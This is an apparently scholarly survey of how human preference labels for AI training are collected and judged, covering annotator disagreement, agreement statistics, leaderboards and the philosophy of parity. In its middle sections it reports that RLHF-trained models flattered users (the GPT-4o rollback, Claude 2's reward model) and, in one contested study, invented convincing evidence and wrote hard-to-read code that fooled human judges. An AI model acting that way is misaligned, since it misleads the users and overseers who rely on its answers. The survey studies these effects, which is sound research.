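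*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) describes "harmonization" procedures in which annotators talk through each disagreement or another annotator breaks the tie. These procedures produce one label whether or not there was one correct answer. Keeping the original answers, along with a record of what changed people's minds, would preserve evidence about whether there was. Disagreement that remains after discussion is a premise in a philosophical argument against realism, but it could also mean that two annotators understood the question differently.

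Two annotators could have the same values but read "helpful" differently, for example, and each could be right about the question she thought she was answering. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing annotators about how they understand the criteria. They also recommend differential item functioning analysis, which tests whether people from different groups answer a question differently even when they are similar on whatever the survey measures. A developer might personalise the model if annotators have different values, but should rewrite the question if they have understood it differently.

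Researchers also disagree about whether a stable mistake counts as noise. Kraus and Kroll define noise as unwanted variation that obscures the true label, which includes stable mistakes. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) defines label noise as a mismatch between what a rater reports and what she thinks, so a misinformed rater who reports her belief accurately produces no noise. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) filters out logically inconsistent labels as errors and models the remaining variation as genuine ambiguity, so it would not filter out a false belief that someone applies consistently.

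### What agreement statistics show

Most annotation teams check quality mainly by measuring how often annotators agree. Raw percentages can mislead, because two people who both give the most common answer nearly every time will often agree even if neither is paying attention. Kraus and Kroll compared two filters that decide which questions to keep from a company's chatbot. The filters agreed on 87% of 7,795 questions, but both rarely flagged anything, and they would have agreed on 86% if they had flagged questions at random at the same rates. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was only 0.09.

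Kappa is for two annotators. Krippendorff's alpha handles any number, including when each judges only some of the items:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

Suppose that every pair in a dataset splits 70/30, and that the more popular output appears equally often on the left and the right. Two annotators then disagree 42% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so alpha is $1 - 0.42/0.50 = 0.16$. Alpha is the same whether the disagreement comes from random slips, different preferences or consistent mistakes, so a low alpha doesn't show that annotators have done poor work.

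A high agreement score doesn't prove that the work is good either. Kraus and Kroll recount a study at the University of California, Los Angeles, whose researchers concentrated on getting coders of television violence to agree. The coders put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category of violence as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*. They had applied the definitions consistently, but few viewers would recognise the result as a measure of violence. Harvey and colleagues interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams. Most of those who managed projects tried to reach high agreement, partly because outsiders expect it, but accepted that it doesn't imply correctness.

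Kraus and Kroll propose treating disagreement differently depending on the task. If annotators are counting words, there is one right answer and disagreement is noise. If they are identifying sexist language, they have to draw on their own beliefs and experiences, so developers should expect valid disagreement and preserve it. Image classification falls in between, because some images remain ambiguous even when guidelines define the categories well. Choosing the better of two AI outputs doesn't fit neatly into any of these types, since a single choice can depend on both a countable fact, such as the number of electors, and a preference for brevity.

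They also warn that subjective tasks contain some noise, and their case study shows how hard that noise is to measure. They asked 80 people whether questions on which the two filters disagreed called for a subjective or value-based answer. Agreement was low, with an alpha of 0.21. They averaged the responses and, because people mostly said yes, chose the stricter filter. Participants had passed an attention check, which makes pure carelessness less likely. But each judged a question only once, so the low alpha could still reflect different ideas of what is subjective, wavering about borderline questions, or both.

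### The Dawid–Skene method

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way of estimating how reliable each observer is without knowing the right answers. Their example was clinicians who recorded different answers about the same patients. A simple version for pairwise comparisons works as follows:

1. Take the majority's choice on each pair as the provisional right answer.
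2. Estimate each annotator's reliability from how often she matches those answers.
3. Estimate the answers again, giving more weight to reliable annotators.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

The full method gives each annotator a separate error rate for each possible true answer, so it can represent a clinician who often misses an illness but rarely diagnoses one that isn't there. It assumes that each item has a single true label and that, given that label, annotators make errors independently. When those assumptions hold, a developer can weight annotators by competence without an answer key.

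The assumption of one true label causes trouble when people want different things. Suppose 70 annotators like short replies and 30 like detailed ones. Half of the pairs differ only in accuracy, and everyone picks the accurate reply. The other half differ only in length. The method takes the majority's choice as the truth, so it estimates that the 30 are right half of the time and gives each of them a weight of $\log(0.5/0.5) = 0$. Their votes therefore count for nothing, even on the accuracy pairs, which they all judged correctly.

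If the 30 had instead chosen detailed replies because of a false belief, the calculation would be the same and its conclusion about length would be correct. The votes alone can't even establish that the majority is the reliable side. If we reverse every estimated answer and change each annotator's reliability from $p$ to $1-p$, the observed votes are exactly as probable as before. Starting from the majority's choice means assuming that most annotators are usually right. A developer could give each group its own true label, but the model could then no longer classify a group's stable answer as a mistake.

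### Studies of why annotators disagree

Harvey and colleagues reviewed 132 publications and used them, along with their interviews, to distinguish five sources of annotation problems:

- Error: the annotator didn't follow the instructions.
- Ambiguity: the instructions don't settle the answer.
- Impossibility: the item doesn't contain enough information to settle it.
- Subjectivity: the answer depends on the annotator's values, beliefs or assumptions.
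- Identity: the wrong kind of annotator answered, as when an AI system labels data meant to record human preferences.

Different sources of disagreement need different remedies. Retraining annotators can reduce errors, but it won't supply information an item lacks. Harvey and colleagues cite evidence that managers often treat all low-agreement labels as errors, then reject the work and refuse to pay for it. They suggest clearer instructions to address subjectivity. That makes sense if a developer wants annotators to apply a policy, but if the aim is to learn what people value, the instructions could remove the differences the developer wants to measure.

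Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the causes of disagreement in two large datasets of comparisons. Four people judged each pair in MultiPref, while three to five people scored both outputs for helpfulness in HelpSteer2. The researchers counted a pair as contested if annotators favoured different outputs and at least one had more than a slight preference. This described 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They developed a list of causes from 100 contested pairs in each dataset, and a pair could have more than one cause.

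| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Different interpretations of a vague prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an output | 14% | 24% |
| Level of technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusing for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusing in different ways | 20% | 0% |
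| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusing for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not annotators' errors. Some of their examples support this well. When a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one person may want 356 words of advice and another 53, and neither seems to be mistaken. But in another example, about an algorithm for finding a generator (a number whose powers produce every element of a mathematical group), one output wrongly recommends the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which lists prime numbers. Anyone who chose that output for its content probably missed the mistake.

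The researchers assigned the causes by reading the outputs, without asking annotators for their reasons. Three of the researchers independently classified 50 further pairs from each dataset and agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58). Reading two outputs can show how they differ, but not why the difference mattered to an annotator. She might choose the longer reply because she likes detail, or because she wrongly takes length as a sign of accuracy.

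Random slips could explain the number of contested pairs. If four annotators each choose the wrong output by mistake 12% of the time, they will disagree on $1 - 0.88^4 - 0.12^4$, or 40%, of pairs. This is almost exactly the rate in MultiPref, although the calculation leaves out ties and the rule about slight preferences. Random slips are a less natural explanation for the 11% of MultiPref pairs on which annotators had strong preferences in both directions.

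Whatever the cause, ordinary reward models did not reflect the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues trained one on combined HelpSteer2 scores, and it predicted an average gap of 1.57 points where annotators agreed on a winner and 1.34 points where they had strong opposing preferences. The researchers also used every annotator's label to train reward models that give each output a distribution of scores, with an average and a spread. The best of these would rank a random contested pair as more divisive than a random uncontested one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and slightly less than that for ordinary reward models. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) continues this approach on four datasets, including these two. A spread fitted to anonymous labels can help a developer find contested outputs, but it doesn't show whether the disagreement comes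 from inconsistent individuals or from differences between groups.

The distribution of scores gives a further clue. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that different people's scores for the same HelpSteer2 output often form separate, polarised clusters. Small random fluctuations around one shared judgement wouldn't normally produce that pattern. Conflicting tastes would, but so would a factual error that only half of the raters noticed.

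Stating the criterion can help when annotators have been judging by different ones. In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), reward models trained on a mixture of opposite preferences tended to learn irrelevant cues, such as text format. Attaching a description of the relevant preference to each pair helped avoid such conflicts and improved labels from language models. This doesn't show which preference is right, but it keeps the reward model from having to fit both to one unstated criterion.

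Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested whether disagreement comes from particular outputs or depends on how researchers ask for judgments. They had 33 computer science students judge 720 pairs of outputs from Bai and colleagues' dataset, with two students per pair. Each student judged the same pairs twice, at different times, once by scoring each output from 1 to 5 and once by choosing between the two outputs or declaring a tie. The researchers deliberately left "quality" undefined in the instructions.

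Neither scoring nor choosing produced clearly better agreement, but the disagreements mostly fell on different items. Students disagreed strongly about 10% of items when scoring and 13% when choosing, and the overlap between these two sets was only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few items are ambiguous in every format and that the two formats may measure different things.

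A student's scores and choices agreed 60% of the time, barely more than the 59% agreement between two different students who were both choosing. The difference was larger on a chance-corrected measure that gives partial credit for ties, with kappas of 0.50 and 0.40. If stable values explained most of the disagreement between students and both formats captured those values, students should have agreed with themselves far more often. Changing the format may have changed their answers, but random slips would also lower self-agreement and change which items students disagreed on. The study can't separate these explanations because nobody judged the same items twice in the same format.

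## Checking human rankings against known answers

Researchers can answer some questions, such as what happens in a story or whether a program passes its tests, without asking annotators. For these questions, they can directly test whether human rankings track quality by counting how often people choose the correct output.

A rater who picks the wrong output may have missed an error or cared more about something other than correctness. Asking raters whether an output is correct, and paying them for right answers, mostly rules out different priorities as the explanation.

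### Agreeing with the user

A reply may please a user by endorsing their mistake. Researchers call this unwarranted agreement *sycophancy*. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how far people favour it when they compare replies. They sampled from three datasets: comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected from Anthropic's crowdworkers, votes by Chatbot Arena users, and Community Alignment, whose annotators live in five countries. Wherever a user had made a claim, a language model judged whether the claim was valid and scored each reply from 0 (strongly challenges the user) to 6 (explicitly endorses the claim).

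| Dataset | Chosen reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference (more minus less) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Leaving out ties, people chose the more agreeable reply about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Some of this is a preference for accuracy, because users are often right. The difference between "more" and "less" varies with the kind of claim:

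| User's claim | Anthropic's crowdworkers | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual, valid | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Factual, contested | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Moral or interpersonal, contested | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Moral or interpersonal, invalid | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

On moral and interpersonal questions, Anthropic's crowdworkers favoured agreement much less when the claim was invalid than when it was merely contested, while Arena voters favoured it slightly more. On Chatbot Arena, the difference rose from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones, but among the crowdworkers it fell from 12.5 to 2.9. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the setting partly explains these results. Arena voters are real users choosing what they personally prefer, while the crowdworkers play the part of a user and Community Alignment's annotators may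 think more explicitly about values.

The answer key in this study came from a language model, which judged whether each claim was valid. The model's judgments of whether a reply agreed inappropriately matched the majority of three human labellers in 92% of 299 examples. Random grading errors would shrink the differences in the tables, but a systematic bias could create or hide differences.

In earlier work, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*) used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's dataset on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more empathetic. They fitted a model to predict the crowdworkers' choices from these features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, but no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Crowdworkers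 also tended to favour more truthful replies.

In a more direct test, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, such as that the sun is yellow when viewed from space. For each one, a language model wrote a persuasive paragraph defending the misconception and another explaining why it was false. Five crowdworkers compared each pair, for 1,330 comparisons in all, and were told not to look anything up. They tended to prefer the truthful paragraph, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions.

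The crowdworkers hadn't stated these misconceptions themselves, so they probably chose wrongly because they couldn't tell which paragraph was true, not because they wanted their own views confirmed. The researchers made the test hard on purpose by using a reward model to pick the most convincing of 4,096 false paragraphs for each misconception. The answer key is also imperfect. Sharma and colleagues accept that some of the "misconceptions" may be true, and the hardest group includes the claim that the keto diet is safe and effective for weight loss, which is far less clear-cut than the colour of the sun.

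Anthropic's reward model for its chatbot Claude 2, which was trained on human comparisons for helpfulness, made similar mistakes. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the false paragraph above the truthful explanation 45% of the time, and above a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right", 95% of the time. The second figure is weaker evidence that the model's scores don't track truth, since a bare correction gives the user almost no information.

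### Confident wording and length

Annotators may also take a confident tone as a sign of accuracy. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested this by instructing language models to answer either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way". Crowdworkers, who couldn't see these instructions, marked the errors in each output. The three researchers checked a subset of 300 outputs themselves. Leaving out refusals to answer, the two groups reported factual errors at these rates:

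| Style of output | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious outputs, but at less than a tenth of the researchers' rate in assertive ones. They had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, so a lack of interest in accuracy is not the obvious explanation. Assertive wording can mislead a whole crowd because every rater sees it.

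The researchers' figures are rough. Their 300 outputs covered five styles, including two that varied the complexity of the language, so each style had about 60 outputs or fewer. The researchers also knew what they were testing and concede that their ratings were not strictly unbiased. The true error rate may not differ between cautious and assertive outputs, but the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too wide to attribute to a small sample.

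Crowdworkers also seem to let their overall impression of a reply affect how they judge particular errors. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed them a reply that a model had written for a different request. Crowdworkers correctly marked these replies as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, even though their instructions said to judge factuality regardless of the request.

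It is less clear how much people care about the errors they notice. In a separate experiment, one group marked errors in 900 outputs and another rated the same outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the ratings most, while factual errors lowered them much less. The raters may have cared less about accuracy than about getting an answer. But since crowdworkers miss many errors, they may not have known which outputs were wrong.

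Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68. Hosking and colleagues note that the influence could run in either direction, because people may see good answers as more assertive. Raters also preferred longer replies, up to the point where the replies became repetitive. A longer reply can contain more useful information, so this preference is not necessarily a mistake.

### Crowd and expert votes on Chatbot Arena

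Chatbot Arena, a site where users write prompts and compare anonymous models' replies, provides some of the best evidence that comparisons track quality. It had collected over 3 million votes by the time of *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025).

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) compared a sample of these votes with experts' judgements of the same replies. Voters and experts agreed on 72% to 83% of comparisons. Two experts agreed with each other on 79.4% in one set and 89.8% in another, so voters sometimes agreed with an expert almost as often as a second expert did. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to voters who made mistakes or missed factual errors.

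These figures imply fairly good accuracy if each pair has one better reply and everyone errs independently. Two experts who are each right with probability $p$ agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, so 79.4% agreement implies 88% accuracy, and 89.8% agreement implies 95%. Voters who agree with such experts 72% to 83% of the time would be right on somewhere between 75% and 93% of pairs. Independence is a generous assumption, though, because experts may also like confident, detailed replies, and would then sometimes agree with voters for that reason rather than because the reply is better.

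Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examined whether votes mean the same thing from one month to the next. They studied 1.26 million Arena votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. Voters can choose a reply, declare a tie or say that both replies are bad. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that voters judged often in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

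The models' ranking barely changed. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. The same voters became harsher over time, and this rise in harshness remained after Chen and colleagues controlled for the language, content and difficulty of prompts. They infer that people's standards rose as AI improved.

This is a good reason to ask annotators to compare outputs instead of labelling each one acceptable or unacceptable. But the data contain no prompts or replies, so they don't show whether voters choose correct answers. The ranking would look just as stable if voters had favored confident wording in both 2023 and 2024.

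### How training enlarges a small bias

Training a language model for high scores can turn even a slight preference in the comparisons, such as 59% to 41% in favour of agreement, into near-uniform behaviour.

The training objective described earlier rewards high scores and penalises drift from the starting model $\pi_0$, with a weight $\beta$ on the penalty. The model that does best by this objective produces output $y$ with probability

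$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model produces two equally good replies equally often, but one is more agreeable. If annotators choose the agreeable one 59% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model scores it $\ln(0.59/0.41)$, or about 0.36, higher. The trained model then produces it $e^{0.36/\beta}$ times as often as the other reply.

| Weight on the drift penalty, $\beta$ | Share of agreeable replies after training |
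|---|---|
| 1 | 59% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.1 | 97% |

With $\beta = 1$, the model reproduces the annotators' proportions. With a weaker penalty, it gives the slightly favoured reply nearly every time.

Training also enlarges a preference for accuracy, so the outcome depends on whether that preference is stronger than the one for agreement. Suppose one reply is correct and contradicts the user, while the other is wrong and agrees with the user. Agreement is again worth 0.36, which is subtracted from the value of correctness to give the correct reply's lead. If annotators would spot the error 75% of the time when nothing else differed, correctness is worth 1.10 and the correct reply leads by 0.74. With $\beta = 0.1$, the trained model gives the correct reply more than 99.9% of the time. If annotators would spot the error only 55% of the time, correctness is worth 0.20 and the wrong reply leads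 by 0.16. The trained model then gives the wrong reply 84% of the time, so training makes this error more common.

Real training doesn't reach this ideal solution, and experiments have found mixed effects. Sharma and colleagues had the Claude 2 reward model choose the best of up to 32 replies. With more replies to choose from, it was less likely to pick one that matched a user's stated belief or repeated a user's mistake, which are both kinds of sycophancy. But the same reward model made even less sycophantic choices when the researchers put an explicit request for truthful answers before the conversation. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to praise an argument because the user liked it. Some sycophancy was present before that stage began, so human comparisons can't be the only cause.

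The researchers also prompted a model to defend the hardest misconceptions and generated 4,096 replies for each. An ideal judge that always prefers truth found a truthful reply about 75% of the time, while the Claude 2 reward model did so only about 25% of the time. For many of these misconceptions, then, the reward model scored a false reply above an available truthful one.

A newer experiment, which used AI judges instead of people, produced a smaller effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that would lead an AI judge to favour sycophantic replies. They trained a small language model on rewards that emphasised these values and compared it with versions trained on rewards that played them down. After 1,000 training steps, the first model's rate of inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher. Randomly chosen values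 raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

### Human approval without correctness

If annotators miss certain errors, RLHF might teach a model to make its errors harder to notice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested for this on two tasks with known answers. In one, a language model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote computer programs.

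They trained the story model with two reward models, one based on Chatbot Arena votes and one on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programs, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people had checked programs mainly by writing two or three simple tests, so they based the reward on whether a program passed the two easiest tests for each problem.

The researchers then hired 35 freelancers, who had three minutes to judge each answer about a story, and 10 students, who had ten minutes to judge each program. The judges decided whether outputs from before and after training were correct, and earned more for correct decisions. Figures below are percentages, except changes in approval, which are in percentage points.

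| Training | Change in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward from Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8, 48.2 | 46.7, 70.2 |
| Stories, reward from judged arguments | +6.0 | 42.9, 58.5 | 41.0, 65.1 |
| Programs, reward from two easy tests | +14.3 | 31.3, 45.7 | 29.6, 47.9 |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. In the second, the judges did worse than chance. They put in at least as much effort after training as before, since they still used the full three minutes on stories and spent slightly longer on programs.

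The trained story model invented more believable evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less when defending a wrong answer. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that people found hard to read, so they relied more on their own tests. One of its programs passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its mistake was easier to find.

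In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the code. The training software had cut the stories so short that in 86% to 88% of cases the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models didn't see the stories at all. A model trained under these conditions can learn to sound right without being able to learn to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model settled on always answering "A" or always answering "B" about 98% of the time.

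They then repeated the experiment with the Arena-based reward, a newer language model that could process whole stories, and a reward model that was also given them. They also had the language model reason step by step before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, compared with about 50% after training in the original setup. When they cut the stories short again and withheld them from the reward model, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. The original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell, did not return, so it may also have depended on the older model. The programming task had a milder version of the truncation problem, with about a third of its problem descriptions cut off.

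Wen told Chandna and colleagues that limiting what the reward models saw was part of the design, because human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen whole stories either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help, such as quotations from the story, and that the published paper doesn't mention the limits.

The criticism doesn't affect every finding equally, because Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the part with human judges. It remains true that paid, motivated people approved most of the trained story model's wrong answers in the sample the researchers compared. But the experiment is now weak evidence that ordinary RLHF makes a model more misleading, since a developer would normally give the model and the reward model the text they need. The worked example above suggests that this matters because rewards for correct answers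 can then compete with a bias towards persuasive wording.

### User ratings and leaderboards

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for people's approval can produce misleading models. They say that training on feedback from users instead of annotators has already caused this in deployed products.

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI withdrew the update in April 2025, days after its release, because the model flattered users and endorsed their ideas too readily. In its post-mortem, OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the existing checks on sycophancy. Before the release, A/B tests, in which different users receive different versions, suggested people liked the update. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave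 more weight to the users' response.

The ratings may have accurately recorded what people liked at the time. On the preference reading, the mistake would be treating a momentary reaction as what users wanted overall, while on the quality reading, users had failed to notice that the replies were worse. The testers had no answer key either, so we can't tell from this episode which reading is right.

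Leaderboards face a similar choice when voters favour long or heavily formatted replies. Chatbot Arena's operators have published rankings that adjust for such features by adding a term to the Bradley–Terry model. For length alone, it looks like this:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma\big(\xi_A - \xi_B + \gamma\,(L_A - L_B)\big)$$

Here $\xi_A$ and $\xi_B$ are the scores of two language models, $L_A$ and $L_B$ are the lengths of their replies, and $\gamma$ is the estimated effect of length on votes. Suppose model $A$ wins 60% of its comparisons with model $B$, a gap of 0.41 in log-odds. If the difference in length accounts for 0.30 of that gap, the corrected gap is 0.11, and $A$ would win about 53% of the time with replies of equal length.

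The correction removes whatever correlates with length. If $A$'s replies are longer because they include a necessary explanation, some of the 0.30 reflects real quality. A developer can't tell how much from the votes alone and would have to check whether the extra text is accurate and useful. If the aim is to record what people like, a preference for longer replies may not need correcting.

### Questions without an answer key

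People's accuracy on facts and programs doesn't show how well they judge tone, offence or moral questions. Annotators could be better at those, because the errors they missed take knowledge or effort to find, while a reader usually notices a patronising tone without looking anything up. They could also be worse, if confident wording makes a poor moral argument seem sound, just as it makes a false statement seem true. Hosking and colleagues could measure the effect of confidence because they could check the facts themselves, but researchers judging a moral argument would only be adding their own opinion.

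When Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied moral and interpersonal claims, Arena voters favoured agreement by 23.4 points if a language model had labelled the user's claim invalid. The voters may have been too willing to be told they were right. Some may instead have disagreed with the label, and these claims, unlike factual or coding questions, have no known answer that would settle who was mistaken.

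## Whether outputs can be ordered on one scale

Even if researchers had an answer key for moral and interpersonal questions, the answers might not fit on a single scale. A reward model needs them to, because giving each output one number assumes that:

1. any two outputs are comparable, so either one is better or they are equally good;
2. "better than" is transitive, so if $A$ is better than $B$ and $B$ is better than $C$, then $A$ is better than $C$;
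3. the gaps add up, so the gap from $A$ to $C$ is the gap from $A$ to $B$ plus the gap from $B$ to $C$.

Facts about quality could meet these conditions when people's preferences don't, or the reverse.

### A warm reply and a precise one

Suppose a user has just learned that she has diabetes and asks what to expect. She gets two replies, $W$, which is warm but general, and $P$, which is precise but rather cold. Neither seems better overall, so perhaps they are equally good.

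Replacing a clumsy sentence in $W$ with a kinder one gives a better version, $W^+$. If $W$ and $P$ were equal, $W^+$ would also be better than $P$, but one kinder sentence doesn't seem enough to make it so. If it isn't, then $W$ and $P$ were not equal, even though neither was better. Philosophers call this the small improvement argument.

Some, including Joseph Raz, conclude that such options are incomparable. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues instead for a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good, which she calls being "on a par". Her case against incomparability starts with a much less precise version of $P$, which is clearly worse than $W$ and therefore comparable with it. A series of tiny improvements in precision turns this reply into $P$. If no tiny step in one respect can turn comparable replies into incomparable ones, $P$ and $W$ must be comparable.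 *Parity and Comparability* objects to this part of her argument. One reason for doubt is that similar reasoning about tiny steps would prove that a heap of sand remains a heap after nearly every grain is removed.

If none of the three standard relations holds, numbers can't represent even the order of the replies, as *Incommensurability and Vagueness* points out. Giving each reply a range of values doesn't help either. Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that ranges are incompatible with parity. Suppose $P^+$ is a slightly more precise version of $P$, and both warm replies are on a par with both precise ones. Suppose also that one reply counts as better exactly when its whole range lies above the other's. Then $P^+$ lies entirely above $P$, and $W^+$ entirely above $W$. The ranges of replies on a par must overlap, so $W^+$ overlaps $P$ and therefore starts below $P^+$. But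 $P^+$ also overlaps $W$ and therefore starts below $W^+$, which is a contradiction.

Preferences can have the same structure. The user may prefer $W^+$ to $W$ but have no preference between $P$ and either of them. She isn't indifferent, because if she were indifferent between $W$ and $P$, she would prefer $W^+$ to $P$.

### Vagueness instead of parity

The philosopher John Broome argues that these cases are vague. On his view, it is indeterminate whether $W$ is better than $P$, much as it can be indeterminate whether someone is bald.

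Broome imagines a long series of warm replies, ranging from much worse than $P$ to much better. Suppose some in the middle are definitely neither better nor worse than $P$. Slightly further up, there should be borderline cases, where $P$ is definitely not better but it is unclear whether the warm reply is. Broome's *collapsing principle* rules these out: if it is false that $y$ is better than $x$, and not false that $x$ is better than $y$, then $x$ is better than $y$. The middle group would therefore need a sharp upper edge. Since the edge seems blurred, Broome concludes that there is no such group, only replies for which it is vague whether they or $P$ are better.

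The collapsing principle is controversial. Elson's *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle* argues that it produces a contradiction whenever there is a borderline case of anything. Gustafsson's *Does the Collapsing Principle Rule Out Borderline Cases?* (2018) rejects that objection but still finds the principle implausible. The vagueness view doesn't depend on the principle, and Elson's *Incommensurability as Vagueness* defends the view without it.

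Suppose reply $W$ scores 8 for warmth and 4 for precision, reply $P$ scores 4 for warmth and 8 for precision, and any weight on warmth between 0.4 and 0.6 is reasonable, with the rest on precision. $W$ wins 6.4 to 5.6 when warmth has a weight of 0.6 and loses by the same margin at 0.4. Raising $W$'s warmth to 8.5 improves it at every weight, but it still loses to $P$ at 0.4. On the vagueness view, it is indeterminate which weight is correct. A defender of parity would say that the replies stand in a definite relation that no single weight captures. A reward model trained on either kind of case still has to produce one ordering.

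### What a forced choice records

When an annotator has to choose between replies $W$ and $P$, she may go by her mood or by whichever criterion she thought of first, so her choice doesn't show that one reply is better. An even split among many annotators doesn't show that the replies are equally good either.

Suppose $W$ and $W^+$ are warm replies and $P$ is a third reply. Annotators split 50–50 between $W$ and $P$ and choose $W^+$ over $P$ 52% of the time, but they choose $W^+$ over $W$ 95% of the time because the two differ in only one sentence. If the gaps added up, $W^+$ would also beat $P$ 95% of the time, since $W$ and $P$ are tied. When the three pairs are equally common, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that $W^+$ beats $P$ 67% of the time and that $P$ beats $W$ 65% of the time. It therefore places $P$ well above $W$ and well below $W^+$, although annotators split almost evenly on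 both pairs.

Votes on Chatbot Arena show a milder version of this pattern. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose et al., 2026) analysed 1.8 million votes on 129 language models and multiplied the Bradley–Terry gap between related models by a factor estimated from the data. Excluding ties, the factor was 1.37 for versions of the same model (95% interval 1.20 to 1.76), 1.26 for different sizes in one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same lab. A factor of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 70% to 76%. Llama 3 70B, for example, beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of decisive votes, whereas their results against other models implied 60.3%.

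Thurstone's model can explain this pattern if people's responses to two outputs can fluctuate together. Responses to very similar outputs probably do, so most of the fluctuation cancels out and a small difference decides more of the comparisons. But voters with different tastes could produce the same pattern, and Bakshi and colleagues accept that Arena data can't distinguish between the two explanations. Correcting for the effect barely changed the leaderboard's order, so a single score per model can rank models fairly well even when it misstates the odds that one model beats another.

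Raters can also split evenly between two outputs when one is much better. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the outputs are close in quality from those where the difference is easy to miss. Because scores follow total win rates, a reply with subtle advantages can score below a worse one that easily beats a third reply, even if most raters choose the better reply in every pair.

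Recording how long people take to decide might help. Xing analysed 31,854 choices by 25 people about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. People took an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest, but a single choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference. This task is also much simpler than judging text, and slow decisions about $W$ and $P$ could reflect parity or a difference that is hard to find.

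### Whether "better than" can run in a circle

The philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin argue that "better than" itself isn't always transitive. A pain very slightly milder than a year of agony, but lasting ten times as long, seems worse than the agony. Repeating this step many times leads to a barely noticeable ache that lasts for an unimaginably long time, with each pain seeming worse than the one before. Yet most people think the ache is better than the year of agony. If all these judgements are correct, "better than" isn't transitive. Chang's *How to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion* discusses arguments of this type, which philosophers call continuum or spectrum arguments.

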